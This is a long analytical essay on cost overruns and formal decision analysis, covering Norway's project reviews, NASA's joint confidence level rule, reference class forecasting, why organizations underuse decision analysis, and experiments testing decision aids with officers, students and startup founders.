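A better measure of accuracy is how widely final costs varied around the estimates. The standard deviation fell from 21.5 to 17.2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few projects. The reform therefore clearly reduced overruns, but perhaps mainly by giving projects larger budgets. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, reaches a similar conclusion and also reports that Norwegian costs often rise substantially during planning, before parliament votes. A road that ministers choose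 at an expected cost of 1 billion kroner counts as under budget if parliament later budgets 1.5 billion and the final cost is 1.4 billion.

Larger budgets also tie up money. The 22 later road projects cost an average of 154 million kroner less than their budgets, or about 3.4 billion in total. A government that held one shared reserve for many projects would need to set aside less money, because some would finish under budget while others overran.

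It is less clear whether Norway now chooses better projects. In 2005 the government added an earlier review, before detailed planning begins, to examine whether a project is the right answer to a problem. *Norwegian state project model* shows that 71 of 128 proposals stopped or went on hold after this review, compared with 29 of 237 after the later review of costs. Some of these projects were probably bad, but the government might have dropped many of them anyway.

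In one case the analysis seems to have influenced the choice. A study of high-speed rail between 2010 and 2012 concluded that the benefits would be very low relative to the cost, and the government turned to regional and commuter trains instead. But evaluators of 20 completed projects gave them good marks for cost and schedule and the lowest marks for benefits relative to costs. In Sweden, researchers found that a project's net benefits had little influence on whether it entered the national plan. Local contributions to its cost and the number of swing voters in the area mattered more.

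### NASA's 70% rule

NASA has tried to budget by probability several times. In the 1960s it used PERT, which combined optimistic, pessimistic and most likely estimates for each task, but dropped it in 1967 after deciding that the gain in accuracy wasn't worth the cost. Since 2009 it has required large projects to calculate a joint confidence level, which is the chance of finishing within both the budget and the schedule. To calculate it, analysts attach costs and risks to every task in the schedule and simulate the whole project.

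NASA normally commits to a budget and launch date that a project has a 70% chance of meeting together. If cost and schedule were independent, the project would need about an 84% chance of meeting each one. The figure is lower in practice because projects that finish late usually also cost more. As in Norway, the project manager works with a smaller budget, which must have at least a 50% chance of being enough, and headquarters can hold the rest in reserve.

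*The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) compared cost and schedule growth between the preliminary design review and launch in 13 missions under the joint confidence level (JCL) policy and 25 missions that had no JCL. Prince managed the engineering cost office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

| Average growth | 13 missions under the rule | 25 missions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 28.0% | 27.5% |
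| Development time | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The two groups were almost identical, but the study is too small to show that the rule had no effect. Cost growth varied so much between missions that the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the rule had cut average growth by more than 30 percentage points, which is more than the average growth itself.

Prince measured growth from each project's own estimate at the design review, before NASA used the 70% calculation to set an official baseline. His presentation also includes those baselines, which the 13 missions exceeded by an average of 14%, about half the growth from the projects' own estimates. Without the Mars Science Laboratory, whose cost more than doubled, average growth was 5% from the baselines and 20% from the projects' own estimates. NASA's commitments were therefore more realistic than the projects' estimates,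 at least partly because they included more reserve. Yet six of the 12 remaining missions exceeded their baselines, when a 70% confidence level implies that no more than about four should.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) is more favorable. It reviewed 22 projects with a combined cost of more than $49 billion and judged that the rule appeared to be helping. But when the auditors examined nine projects in depth, they found serious weaknesses in the schedules, risk assessments or cost estimates of five. Some staff considered the analysis just another task to finish before development could start. The auditors told NASA to require historical data in the simulations and to base budgets on the results, instead of using them to validate existing budgets.

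GAO's *NASA* (2026), published in July, reports that only three of the 18 major projects in development had cost overruns in the past year, totaling $501 million. The group's cumulative overruns were nearly $4.7 billion. Almost 75% of that came from the Orion crew capsule, for which NASA had completed a joint confidence analysis in 2015. A rule that works for most projects can therefore still leave an agency with a large total overrun because of one project. GAO's totals don't show whether the rule reduces overruns, since every project in the group could have overrun more or less without it.

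GAO also notes that NASA cut 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, and that 25 of NASA's 36 major projects have reported effects. An estimate made in 2015 could hardly have included this risk. Such a cut can slow many tasks at once, but it isn't an item in any budget.

### Forecasting from past projects

Reference class forecasting, the method that outperformed Norwegian oil companies' own production forecasts, avoids adding up items. The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed it for construction from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster:

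1. chooses a class of similar completed projects
2. records how far each one's final cost exceeded its estimate
3. uses that distribution to adjust the estimate for the new project.

In a rail example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), investors who accept a 50% risk of an overrun should add 40% to the usual kind of estimate. A line estimated at $5 billion would therefore get a budget of $7 billion. Investors who wanted a lower risk would have to add more.

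The method's main advantage is that past overruns already include everything an item-by-item simulation tends to miss. If steel and labor costs rose together, planners forgot a station, or managers spent all the money they saved, the final costs reflect it, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate correlations.

According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), choosing the class in reference class forecasting takes judgment as well as science, and the hardest part is finding enough past projects with reliable data. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) notes that the method assumes a project will do no better or worse than similar ones did. A planner can adjust the forecast for a project that seems unusually safe, but this brings back the personal judgment the method was meant to avoid. *Why are Megaprojects, Including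 Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late* (2018) says the method doesn't apply to a radically new nuclear plant design because there is no suitable class.

### Optimism, deception or selection

Flyvbjerg's case for the method depends partly on why projects overrun. In his data, final costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) attributes this to optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect things to go well, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. He argues that if the errors were honest technical mistakes, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and estimators would learn from them.

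Other researchers emphasize ordinary difficulties. Some argue that large projects are too complex and too different from one another for planners to learn much from past mistakes, and that prices can change greatly between the estimate and the end of construction. Odeck and colleagues accept that many studies accuse planners of dishonesty, but say decisive proof has been hard to find.

Honest mistakes also don't have to balance out. A planner is more likely to forget a drainage system that a road needs than to include one that it doesn't need. Overruns can also come from the optimizer's curse if a government funds the projects that look cheapest for what they offer. These overruns would persist for decades even if every planner was honest and unbiased. We can't tell from an average overrun which of these explanations is right.

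The cause of overruns may not matter for forecasting at first, since adding 40% to estimates corrects for optimism, deception and selection alike. It matters more once planners know about the correction. An honest optimist will keep making the same estimates, so the 40% will still be about right, but a promoter who wants approval can lower the initial estimate to offset it.

### Tests of reference class forecasting

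Flyvbjerg writes in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005) that reference class forecasting "has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting". The American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005. But the first comprehensive guidelines for using it on transport projects dated from 2004, so planners could hardly have finished many large projects under them by 2005.

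An independent test gave less encouraging results. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied an Australian state road authority that based its contingency ranges on past projects and checked its estimates against historical data. They compared its road projects with construction projects that probably used a fixed percentage for contingency, and with water projects whose estimators had simulated the cost of each component. The last column of the table combines the average error and the spread of the errors as √(average² + standard deviation²).

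| Method | Projects | Average difference from estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Ranges based on past projects | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Simulation of components | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 | 6.9 |

About 75% of the roads stayed within their estimates. Liu and colleagues consider the road authority's method an improvement, because earlier studies of infrastructure had found average overruns of about 35%. But its estimates were the least accurate of the three. As with the Norwegian budgets, the projects overran less often because the estimates were generous.

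The comparison is rough because the groups contained different kinds of project. Project managers reported the results for the fixed-percentage group themselves, and could count client-approved changes as part of the original budget. The road authority also mixed reference class forecasting with fixed contingency, so stricter use of reference class forecasting might have produced better results.

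The water projects were close to ideal for simulation, which may explain why its good result there seems to conflict with IPA's finding. One team made all the estimates, and experts and stakeholders discussed the risks of each component in workshops. Liu and colleagues also excluded projects with major scope changes, for which simulation works least well. Eleven projects are too few to show that simulation is generally better, but the result is consistent with AACE International's advice to use it for well-defined projects.

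Reference class forecasting could also help governments choose between projects, because different kinds of project overrun by different amounts. Suppose planners estimate that a rail line and a road would each cost $100 million, and the benefits are worth $150 million for the rail line and $140 million for the road. The rail line looks better by $10 million. If both overrun by the averages in Flyvbjerg's data, the rail line will cost $145 million and the road $120 million, leaving net benefits of $5 million and $20 million. A planner who added these average overruns to the estimates before the decision would choose the road. For two rail lines, the correction adds the same percentage to both estimates, so it doesn't help identify which planner was more optimistic.

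## Why organizations use formal decision analysis less than its advocates expected

Norway and NASA require probabilistic estimates for their large projects, but most organizations can choose whether to use decision analysis, and the method's founders expected far more of them to use it. Rex Brown, a junior member of the Harvard team that developed the method in the 1960s, recalls in *Making decision research useful* (Brown, 2006) that the team was convinced it would revolutionize how people everywhere went about their business. In the 1980s, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the economist Herbert Simon found that people used such tools on only a tiny fraction of the decisions that could benefit from them. In *Decision Aiding Research Needs*, Brown (2008) calls the progress since then modest.

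Newman, Begg and Welsh (2018), in *Why are decisions for oil and gas projects not always made*, cite estimates by Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of decision analysis, that rest on his judgment rather than a count of decisions. Of every 1,000 decisions worth careful thought, Keeney believed that 30 got a qualitative decision analysis and 10 a quantitative one, but that 200 should get a partial analysis and 50 a complete one.

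### Non-use, partial use and use for show

A company may never use decision analysis, use only parts of it, or carry out an analysis that doesn't affect what the company does. Surveys often don't distinguish between these cases.

Among the 20 UK oil operators that Macmillan scored, the most common pattern was to use only some methods of decision analysis. Most of them routinely used decision trees and simulated a prospect's reserves, but none routinely simulated its economics. Only three routinely used portfolio theory, which accounts for how the risks of different projects offset each other, and none routinely used option theory, which puts a value on the freedom to wait or stop. In most companies, the main board never saw the decision trees.

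Using only part of the method can lead to the wrong choice. Macmillan found that companies typically based their economic calculations on a single reserves figure, usually the median or the mean. Suppose a $10 million well is sure to find oil, with a 30% chance of 10 million barrels, a 40% chance of 40 million and a 30% chance of 150 million. Each barrel earns $2, but developing the field costs $100 million. Only the largest field is worth developing, and it would earn $200 million after that cost, so the well's expected value is 0.3 × 200 − 10 = $50 million. A company that used the median of 40 million barrels would decide the field was not worth developing and expect to lose $10 million on the well. With the mean of 64 million barrels, it would expect to gain only $18 million.

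Macmillan also found that in companies without a well-defined procedure, staff often did the analysis only to satisfy the bureaucracy. One interviewee said that when managers like a project with a highly negative expected value, they can "go back and fiddle the numbers" or overrule the result on the grounds that the project is strategically good.

Later surveys also found uneven use. Schlumberger's *Perceived Value and Popularity of Decision Analysis Tools in Upstream Asset Valuations* (2012) reports a survey of 308 respondents, which found that the oil industry accepted some tools universally, some partly and some not at all. Larger companies used several of the tools more than smaller ones did. Some well-established tools had trouble gaining acceptance even though their users valued them. Outside the oil industry, few large American companies used simulation or decision trees.

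### Six possible reasons

Newman and colleagues investigated why oil and gas companies don't use decision analysis more. They interviewed 34 senior people from six companies, with an average of 29 years in the industry, and then received 78 replies to an online survey. About half of the interviewees probably answered the survey too. Of the survey respondents, 94% agreed that companies should use decision analysis for major project decisions, but only 50% agreed that companies did, and 36% disagreed.

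The researchers tested six possible reasons for low use. Three concern decision quality, which they define by six elements: problem framing, alternatives, information, values, reasoning and commitment to act.

| Proposed reason | Main evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| People don't understand the method well | The 19 interviewees who said they knew the six elements named 2.4 on average | Yes |
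| People think the method is complicated | 32% called decision analysis complicated and 51% disagreed | No |
| People rely mainly on experience and judgment | 55% agreed and 31% disagreed | Yes |
| Schedules drive projects | 97% agreed and 2% disagreed | Yes |
| Teams don't know what the decision maker requires | 92% said teams spend time clarifying this | No |
| Teams don't assess decision quality early enough to plan their work | 57% said teams assess it early and 30% disagreed | No |

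The most striking evidence points to poor understanding. In the survey, 90% denied being unfamiliar with decision analysis and 84% said they regularly checked decision quality before deciding. Yet only 12 of the 34 interviewees could name three or more of the six elements of decision quality, and nobody could name all six. One of Macmillan's interviewees described a similar misunderstanding. When he showed his board the combined expected value of nine projects, the directors concluded that the whole company was worth only £50 million.

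Many respondents agreed with some of these statements, but that doesn't show that the conditions described cause low use. If schedules drive 97% of projects, schedule pressure is too common to easily explain why some companies use decision analysis and others don't, though it could still reduce use everywhere. A better test would check whether respondents who reported more schedule pressure also reported less use.

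The statistical test was also lenient. Three of the seven possible answers to each question expressed agreement, so Newman and colleagues tested whether more than three-sevenths of people, or 43%, had agreed. The share who relied mainly on experience, 55%, passed this test. But if exactly half of all such staff did so, a sample of 78 would show at least 55% about one time in five. People can also rely on experience while using decision analysis, since an analysis needs expert judgments about probabilities.

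Most participants worked in Australia, about two-thirds came from two companies, and no decision analysts answered the survey. The survey didn't define "decision analysis", so some participants may have counted any careful study or a single decision tree as decision analysis. The true rate of full use could therefore be well below 50%.

### Cost, distrust and loss of control

Managers may also avoid the method because it takes too long. An interviewee told Macmillan that his company could barely collect the data for one economic estimate, and that if it tried to collect enough for a simulation, "the system would break down". Skipping an analysis for this reason can be sensible. Suppose a study costs $0.2 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a choice worth $5 million more, so its expected benefit is $0.5 million. If waiting for the study also creates a 10% chance of losing a $5 million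 opportunity to a competitor, the expected loss from the delay is $0.5 million, and the study isn't worth doing.

However, companies may overestimate the benefits of speed. Newman and colleagues cite research in which schedule-driven projects tended to take longer, cost more and produce less. But companies may have been more likely to rush projects already in trouble, so the research doesn't prove that rushing caused the poor results.

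Other managers distrust the calculations. One interviewee described colleagues who were "suspicious of a mathematical black box" and doubted that simulations properly handled the relationships between inputs. Another said he had once shown that changing the assumed relationships could alter the estimated reserves by 20% without breaking any rule.

Distrust can be reasonable even if the model is usually right. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) shows that accepting a model's advice only some of the time is counterproductive unless users can tell when they or the model are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80% of yes-or-no decisions and a manager is right about 70%. If the manager picks a side at random whenever they disagree, he will be right 75% of the time, which is worse than always following the model. But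 if the model is right only 60% of the time, he should ignore it. A manager with no record of the model's past accuracy doesn't know whether to follow it or ignore it.

Some managers fear losing discretion. An interviewee told Macmillan that a decision tree lets everyone see the answer, which is "a very real threat to the decision-maker". A manager at another company preferred blind faith "because then you are the boss". But both men worked for companies in the top half of Macmillan's ranking, and the first man's company tied for the highest score. Such fears evidently don't always stop a company from using the method, though they may affect how closely its managers attend to the results.

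An analysis also threatens people who want a particular project approved. One of Macmillan's interviewees explained that "the man across the corridor is competing for the same funds". Sponsors therefore have reason to resist an independent analysis, but also to commission a favorable one. Brown found that clients tended to cancel a study once it seemed to be heading toward an answer they didn't want. The US Navy once asked his firm to help Congress decide whether to buy aircraft carriers or bombers, but the Navy lost interest when he insisted on publishing the findings, whatever they were. Competition for funds may thus reduce the use of formal analysis overall while increasing its use for show.

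### Analysts who put their method first

In *The Operation Was a Success but the Patient Died*, Brown (2005) puts much of the blame on analysts. He argues that their professional training can lead them to pay more attention to the analysis than to what the decision maker needs. Their analysis may be technically sound but leave out important knowledge or answer the wrong question. The staff who hire analysts can have financial or other conflicts of interest that make this worse.

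His clearest example is an old study for Ford in Britain, which suspected it had too many parts depots in southeast England. A group from the London School of Economics built a sophisticated transportation model and recommended closing three of the seven. Ford did so, and trucks had to circle the remaining depots waiting for space. The analysts had calculated each depot's capacity as width times height times length, as if workers could fill the building to the ceiling. If workers could use only 60% of the space, four equal depots would hold as much as 2.4 full ones. Anyone who managed stock at Ford could have pointed out the mistake.

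Brown's cases come from his own career, so they can't show how common such failures are. He also observes that the satisfied clients in published success stories are often the staff who commissioned the work, not the people who had to make the decision. *Erratum*, a published response to Brown, argues that an analysis can still be useful when the client decides against it. The client may have learned something from it or had good reasons that the model left out.

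### Analysis as a signal

Some organizations do far more analysis than they use. In a 1981 paper, Martha Feldman and James March argued that organizations also gather more information than they use and still ask for more. This is puzzling if information serves only to improve decisions, because information that can't change a decision would then be worthless.

Feldman and March's explanation is that information is also a symbol. People outside a decision usually can't judge how good it was, but they can see how much information the manager collected. According to the blog Eight to Late's (2012) account of their paper, the volume of information becomes a measure of the decision maker's competence. A manager can therefore benefit from commissioning a report even if he never reads it.

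In the earlier drilling example, a survey that was right 60% of the time was worth nothing because the company would drill regardless of the result. But if the well turned out dry, the manager could tell the board that he had ordered a survey first. Since people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, this protection may be worth a lot to him, even though the company pays for the survey.

Organizations can signal to outsiders in the same way. *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie* (Abrahamson and Beaumard, 2008) describes the symbolic fronts that organizations present to the stakeholders whose resources they depend on. A company might build a simulation mainly to satisfy its bank.

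Analysis can have several purposes at once. Ann Langley's 1989 field study of three organizations (reprinted as *In search of rationality* by Johnson, Langley and colleagues, 2010) identified four main groups of purposes for formal analysis: information, communication, direction and control, and symbolism. An exploration chief might order a study to learn the chance of oil, to persuade a partner, to make the geologists finish their work, and to show the board that he is careful. A survey that counts this study as "use" doesn't show whether the study could have changed the decision to drill.

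Analysis done for symbolic or political purposes can still be useful. Langley argues that when people have different goals, analysis can improve decisions indirectly, because they debate ideas more thoroughly and catch errors before acting. In *Formal analysis and strategic decision making*, Langley (1991) suggests that organizations may need more formal analysis when their decisions require more social interaction. But in *Between "Paralysis by Analysis" and "Extinction by Instinct"*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, she writes that the extra analysis people produce when they face conflict and uncertainty sometimes has little effect on the decision.

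### Company prediction markets

Companies have also given up forecasting methods with a good record. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews evidence that these markets usually beat moderately sophisticated alternatives. Election-eve forecasts from the Iowa Electronic Markets were off by an average of 1.33 percentage points.

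Hewlett-Packard and Google were among the first companies to run prediction markets for their employees, and Microsoft, Intel and Ford were among those that followed, according to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016). Several companies later closed their markets. Google let its first one lapse but eventually started another, which had gathered more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023).

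An internal prediction market can embarrass the people with the power to close it. If a manager has promised the board that a product will launch in June and employees put the chance at 40%, the market price reveals the problem months before the deadline. A company that closed its market to avoid such embarrassment would lose accurate forecasts.

The closings alone don't show that this happened. Employees may have lost interest, or the questions they traded on may not have affected any decision. Internal markets are also less reliable than the results from election markets suggest. Researchers found that prices in Google's internal market were too optimistic, and employees with bad news may prefer not to reveal it by trading. At most, the closings show that a reputation for accuracy isn't enough to keep a forecasting method in use.

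### Does low use show that the method doesn't pay?

Some critics treat low use as evidence against decision analysis itself. Macmillan cites the critic Tocher, who argued in the 1970s that managers don't use it because it adds no value to their decisions. An economic version of the argument has two premises:

1. If decision analysis paid, competition would have spread it.
2. It has not spread.
3. So it does not pay.

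Limited use of formal decision analysis doesn't prove that it fails to pay. Few organizations use the complete method, but many use parts of it. Most of the companies Macmillan studied routinely used decision trees, and nearly all large British companies came to use net present value. Adoption can also be slow. In 1975 only about a third of the British companies surveyed used net present value, so limited use would have counted against that method too. Its later spread didn't prove that it paid, either.

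The first premise is weaker because competition can spread a method only if companies can see that it works, the people who choose methods gain from using it, or companies that don't use it lose business to those that do.

The benefits of formal decision analysis are hard to see, even for a company that has drilled hundreds of wells, but managers can easily see disappointing results. *Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry* (Mackie, 2007) places the industry at the forefront of decision analysis, behind perhaps only finance, yet reports that most of the industry's portfolios fall short of their expected results. The optimizer's curse would produce some shortfall even if the analysis had improved every choice, but a manager who sees only the shortfall may conclude that the method failed.

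The people who decide whether to use the method may also lose more from it than they gain. If decision analysis adds $5 million a year to profits, a division head who owns 0.1% of the company gains $5,000 a year, but he may lose a favorite project and the promotion that would have come with it.

Competition is slow to eliminate companies that lack a small advantage. Suppose decision analysis adds half a percentage point to a company's annual return, and each company's return varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 25 points. After 20 years, a company that doesn't use the method would be ahead of an otherwise identical company that does about 47% of the time. Government agencies don't face this kind of competition.

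If formal decision analysis added ten points a year, a company that didn't use it would be ahead of one that did only about 10% of the time, and rivals would probably have noticed. Low use is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit, but stronger evidence against the claim that companies routinely miss half or more of a decision's potential value.

A critic can reply that advocates could explain away any failure to adopt the method. They could say that managers who never tried it don't understand it, and that those who tried it and stopped were protecting their power or had hired bad analysts. Hall (1976) described both sides of this dispute in *Rationality, irrationality, and the policy formulation process in large organizations*. Advocates of formal planning called for better theories and tools, while their opponents told horror stories about planning systems and called for more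 skill and judgment.

Explanations for why organizations use formal decision analysis less than its advocates expected should lead to predictions that could turn out to be false. If poor understanding is the main obstacle, people who learn the method should keep using it. If managers avoid it because they would lose power, owners who run their own companies should use it more than hired managers of similar companies. If managers avoid it because nobody has shown that it works, as Clemen believed, a convincing demonstration should increase its use.

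The little evidence on the first prediction is unfavorable. Several members of the original Harvard team became successful in business and government, and two of Brown's students came to head a billion-dollar company. All of them told Brown that they made little explicit use of the tools. Brown also reported that General Motors, once a leading corporate user, had almost entirely given up the method. A lack of training can hardly explain these cases. Brown's colleagues and former students did say that their training had improved their informal decisions. If so, surveys of use would miss part of the method's benefit, but the only evidence for that benefit is their own impressions.

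## Experiments and other ways to measure the effect of a decision aid

An experiment would be the most convincing evidence that decision analysis works, because assigning the decision aid at random avoids confounding. Researchers have run such experiments with naval officers, company founders and patients, but rarely with executives making a large company's biggest choices.

### Naval officers and an imaginary attack

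One early experiment tested something close to a full decision analysis. In *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid*, Christen and Samet (1980) asked 24 reserve naval intelligence officers to judge whether an enemy was about to attack. Each officer read about two crises, one that led to an attack and one that didn't. After each of five intelligence summaries, he recommended one of four levels of alert.

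The researchers randomly chose 12 officers to work with a computer program. It prompted them for probabilities and for how much they would regret each combination of alert level and enemy action. After each summary, it updated the chance of attack by Bayes' rule and showed which alert level had the highest expected utility, but the officers were free to ignore it.

| Recommended alert | Attack, with aid | Attack, without aid | No attack, with aid | No attack, without aid |
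|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| Military vigilance | 8% | 25% | 37% | 52% |
| Simple alert | 18% | 47% | 18% | 8% |
| Reinforced alert | 67% | 20% | 35% | 0% |

Christen and Samet counted only the highest alert as correct when an attack was coming, and only "none" as correct when no attack was coming. By that standard, the aid raised the share of correct choices before an attack from 20% to 67%, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. When no attack was coming, the share fell from 40% to 10%, but chance could explain that difference. Averaged over both situations, officers with the aid were right 38% of the time, and officers without it were right 30% of the time.

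The ranking reverses under a looser standard that counts either of the two highest alerts as correct before an attack and either of the two lowest as correct otherwise. By that standard, the aided officers were right 66% of the time and the unaided officers 80%.

The aid mainly made officers recommend higher alerts, whether or not an attack was coming. The value of that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Before an attack, the aided officers' recommendations averaged 0.55 steps too low, compared with 1.21 for the others. With no attack coming, they averaged 1.78 steps too high, compared with 0.68. If half of such crises lead to an attack, the aid was an improvement only if a step too low is at least 1.7 times as harmful as a step too high (the 1.10-step increase in the second error divided by the 0.66-step decrease in the first). If one crisis in 20 leads to an attack, a step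 too low would have to be about 32 times as harmful.

The scoring could also penalize a sensible choice. Before the main experiment, a separate group of analysts judged how strongly the summaries pointed to each outcome. In the Balkan crisis without an attack, their estimates for the last summary favored "no attack" by only 2.3 to 1. They had put the chance of attack at 64% from the background information, so that evidence would lower it only to about 43%. Few commanders would stand their troops down with a 43% chance of attack, but an officer who kept them on alert got no credit.

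The experiment tests whether an analysis changes choices and, less convincingly, whether it improves them. The program's recommendations were correct a third more often than the choices of the officers who used it, so the officers lost part of its benefit by overruling it. The experimenter who guided them through the program knew the right answer and could have influenced them despite taking care not to.

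### Confidence and performance

Most laboratory studies have tested simpler software, usually on students. Ramon Aldag and Daniel Power studied DECAID, a program that led users through defining a question, listing goals and alternatives, and choosing. According to Power's *Designing and Developing A Computerized Decision Aid*, students who used it in a small trial in 1976 wrote reports that differed little from other students' reports, though some borrowed the program's headings. In an experiment Aldag and Power published in 1986, users liked the program and felt more confident about their decisions, but independent judges did not rate their case analyses any higher. A business case has no known right answer, so the judges may have missed a real improvement, but the users' confidence is not evidence that there was one.

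A task with measurable results gives a clearer comparison. In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, Davis, Kottemann and Remus had people schedule production in a simulated factory. Some could use what-if analysis, which shows the predicted result of a plan before the user commits to it. What-if analysis improved performance for about half the participants and worsened it for the rest, yet all but one believed it had helped, and they still believed this after seeing results that showed the opposite. In *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994) again found that users overestimated how much such a tool helped them.

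In another experiment, *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, participants managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of them had a what-if tool. Overall, the tool made little difference to performance or confidence. But the worst-performing quarter of its users were significantly more confident than the worst-performing quarter of those without it. If a company asked these users whether the tool worked, the worst performers would give the most misleading answers.

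Overconfidence can also stop people from using a good aid. Sieck and Arkes asked participants to predict whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Participants seldom looked at it, and their predictions were less accurate than the equation's. Telling them the outcomes, or how their confidence compared with their accuracy, did not reduce their overconfidence. A more elaborate comparison of their confidence and accuracy did, and their judgments improved because they relied more on the equation. Because the equation had at first had little influence on what participants believed, making it more accurate would probably not have helped much by itself.

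Software can also make the analysis worse. In *The Impact of DSS Use and Information Load on Errors*, Williams, Dennis and colleagues (2008) tested a program for the analytic hierarchy process, the method of comparing options two at a time. Users made fewer errors of logic, such as misjudging which criteria mattered, but more mechanical errors, such as entering a wrong value, and on balance their decisions were worse. Mechanical errors are easier to fix than errors of judgment, so the result is stronger evidence against that program than against structured methods in general.

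### Business games and uncooperative students

Business games let researchers follow a team through a series of decisions. In 1988, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell wrote in *Decision Support System Effectiveness* that the value of computer support for decisions "remains unproven" because most claims rested on anecdotes or cases. In their experiment, teams of three students ran a simulated company for eight rounds. Teams with a financial planning program earned significantly more than teams without it, and their profits varied less. They took longer to decide in the first three rounds but not after that, and their advantage in earnings also took time to appear.

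Affisco and Chanin (1990), in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*, tried to repeat this result with 16 teams in a different game. Eight teams got spreadsheets for planning production and buying materials. The two groups performed about equally in the first simulated year. In the second, the teams with spreadsheets had significantly lower manufacturing costs and somewhat higher earnings relative to the cost of goods sold.

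After the game, two of the control teams admitted they had secretly built their own spreadsheets. Two of the treated teams had printed the required output to satisfy the instructor and then made their decisions on paper. If a quarter of each group does the opposite of what the experimenter intended, the measured difference is half the true effect (75% − 25%), and detecting it takes four times as many teams.

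Affisco and Chanin moved these four teams to the group that matched their behavior and repeated the analysis. The difference in earnings was significant, but the difference in manufacturing costs no longer was. It is safer to compare the groups as the experimenters first formed them. Students who build a spreadsheet in secret are probably keener or more skilled than average, so moving them makes the aid look better than it is.

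Both games also drew all the teams with the aid from one class and all the teams without it from another, so a difference between the classes could be mistaken for an effect of the aid. A test of a computer program also may not separate the effect of its method from the effect of using a computer. Affisco and Chanin describe an experiment by Cats-Baril and Huber in which students planned their careers. Simple rules for thinking through the problem improved the plans about as much on paper as on a computer.

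### Following real decisions forward

Students in a game don't face the career risks and office rivalries that managers do. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, studied 52 real strategic decisions in 24 companies. They recorded how managers made each decision and later measured how far it had achieved management's goals. Decisions were more effective when managers collected information and used analytical techniques, and less effective when they used power or pursued hidden agendas.

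The main strength of this design is the order of measurement, since managers in the McKinsey survey already knew the result when they described the process. *Revisiting strategic decision success* used a still weaker design than the survey's. It classified 16 well-known corporate decisions from the 1990s and concluded that success is unlikely without a formal process, but anyone who classifies a famous failure is likely to find fault with how the company decided.

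Studies that follow decisions forward cover the whole path from process to result, but they can't isolate the effect of analysis, because able managers may both analyze more and execute better. Dean and Sharfman partly addressed this problem by adjusting for how well the company carried out each decision and how favorable conditions were. But if careful analysis improves execution by winning people's commitment, adjusting for execution removes that benefit from the measured effect of analysis.

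The sample is also small. A study of 52 independent decisions has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.38, but decisions from the same company aren't fully independent, so the chance here is probably lower. Small studies that find a significant relationship tend to exaggerate its size, because a modest estimate would not have been significant. Dean and Sharfman's finding is therefore better evidence that process and success are correlated than of how much a company would gain by changing its process.

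### Teaching founders to test their ideas

New companies are numerous and small enough for a randomized trial. In 2020 Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues published *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, a paper on a trial with 116 Italian startups. Every founder attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. In half the startups, chosen at random, founders also learned to set out a theory of why their idea should succeed, turn it into hypotheses and test them rigorously. Because both groups had ten sessions, extra attention from instructors can't explain any difference in results between them.

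The researchers followed the startups for about a year. Founders who learned the method earned more and were more likely to switch to a different idea. In *Think Again*, the psychologist Adam Grant puts average revenue at over $12,000 in the treated group and under $300 in the control group. With about 58 startups in each group, one company earning $600,000 would raise its group's average by more than $10,000, so the ratio of these averages is a poor guide to what a typical founder gains.

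The treated startups in this first trial were no more likely than the others to close in their early stages. In 2024 Camuffo and colleagues combined this trial with three others, for a total of 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. In the larger sample, treated founders were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to change direction a few times, while other founders tended to change either never or repeatedly.

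More closures can be a benefit because most new ideas are bad, and a founder who learns early that an idea is bad saves money and time. Suppose ten founders each have an idea. If they persist, two ideas will earn 100 each and eight will lose 20 each. Closing early costs 5 per idea.

| What the founders do | Number that close | Total gain | Average among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All persist | 0 | 40 | 4 |
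| Five with bad ideas close | 5 | 115 | 28 |
| Five with bad ideas and one with a good idea close | 6 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, training has made the founders worse off as a group, even though the surviving companies look better than they would have without it. A researcher therefore can't judge the training by the number of closures or by the survivors' revenue, and has to include every startup that began the trial, even those that closed. Even this leaves out what a founder who quits earns in her next job and what the abandoned idea might have earned after the trial ended.

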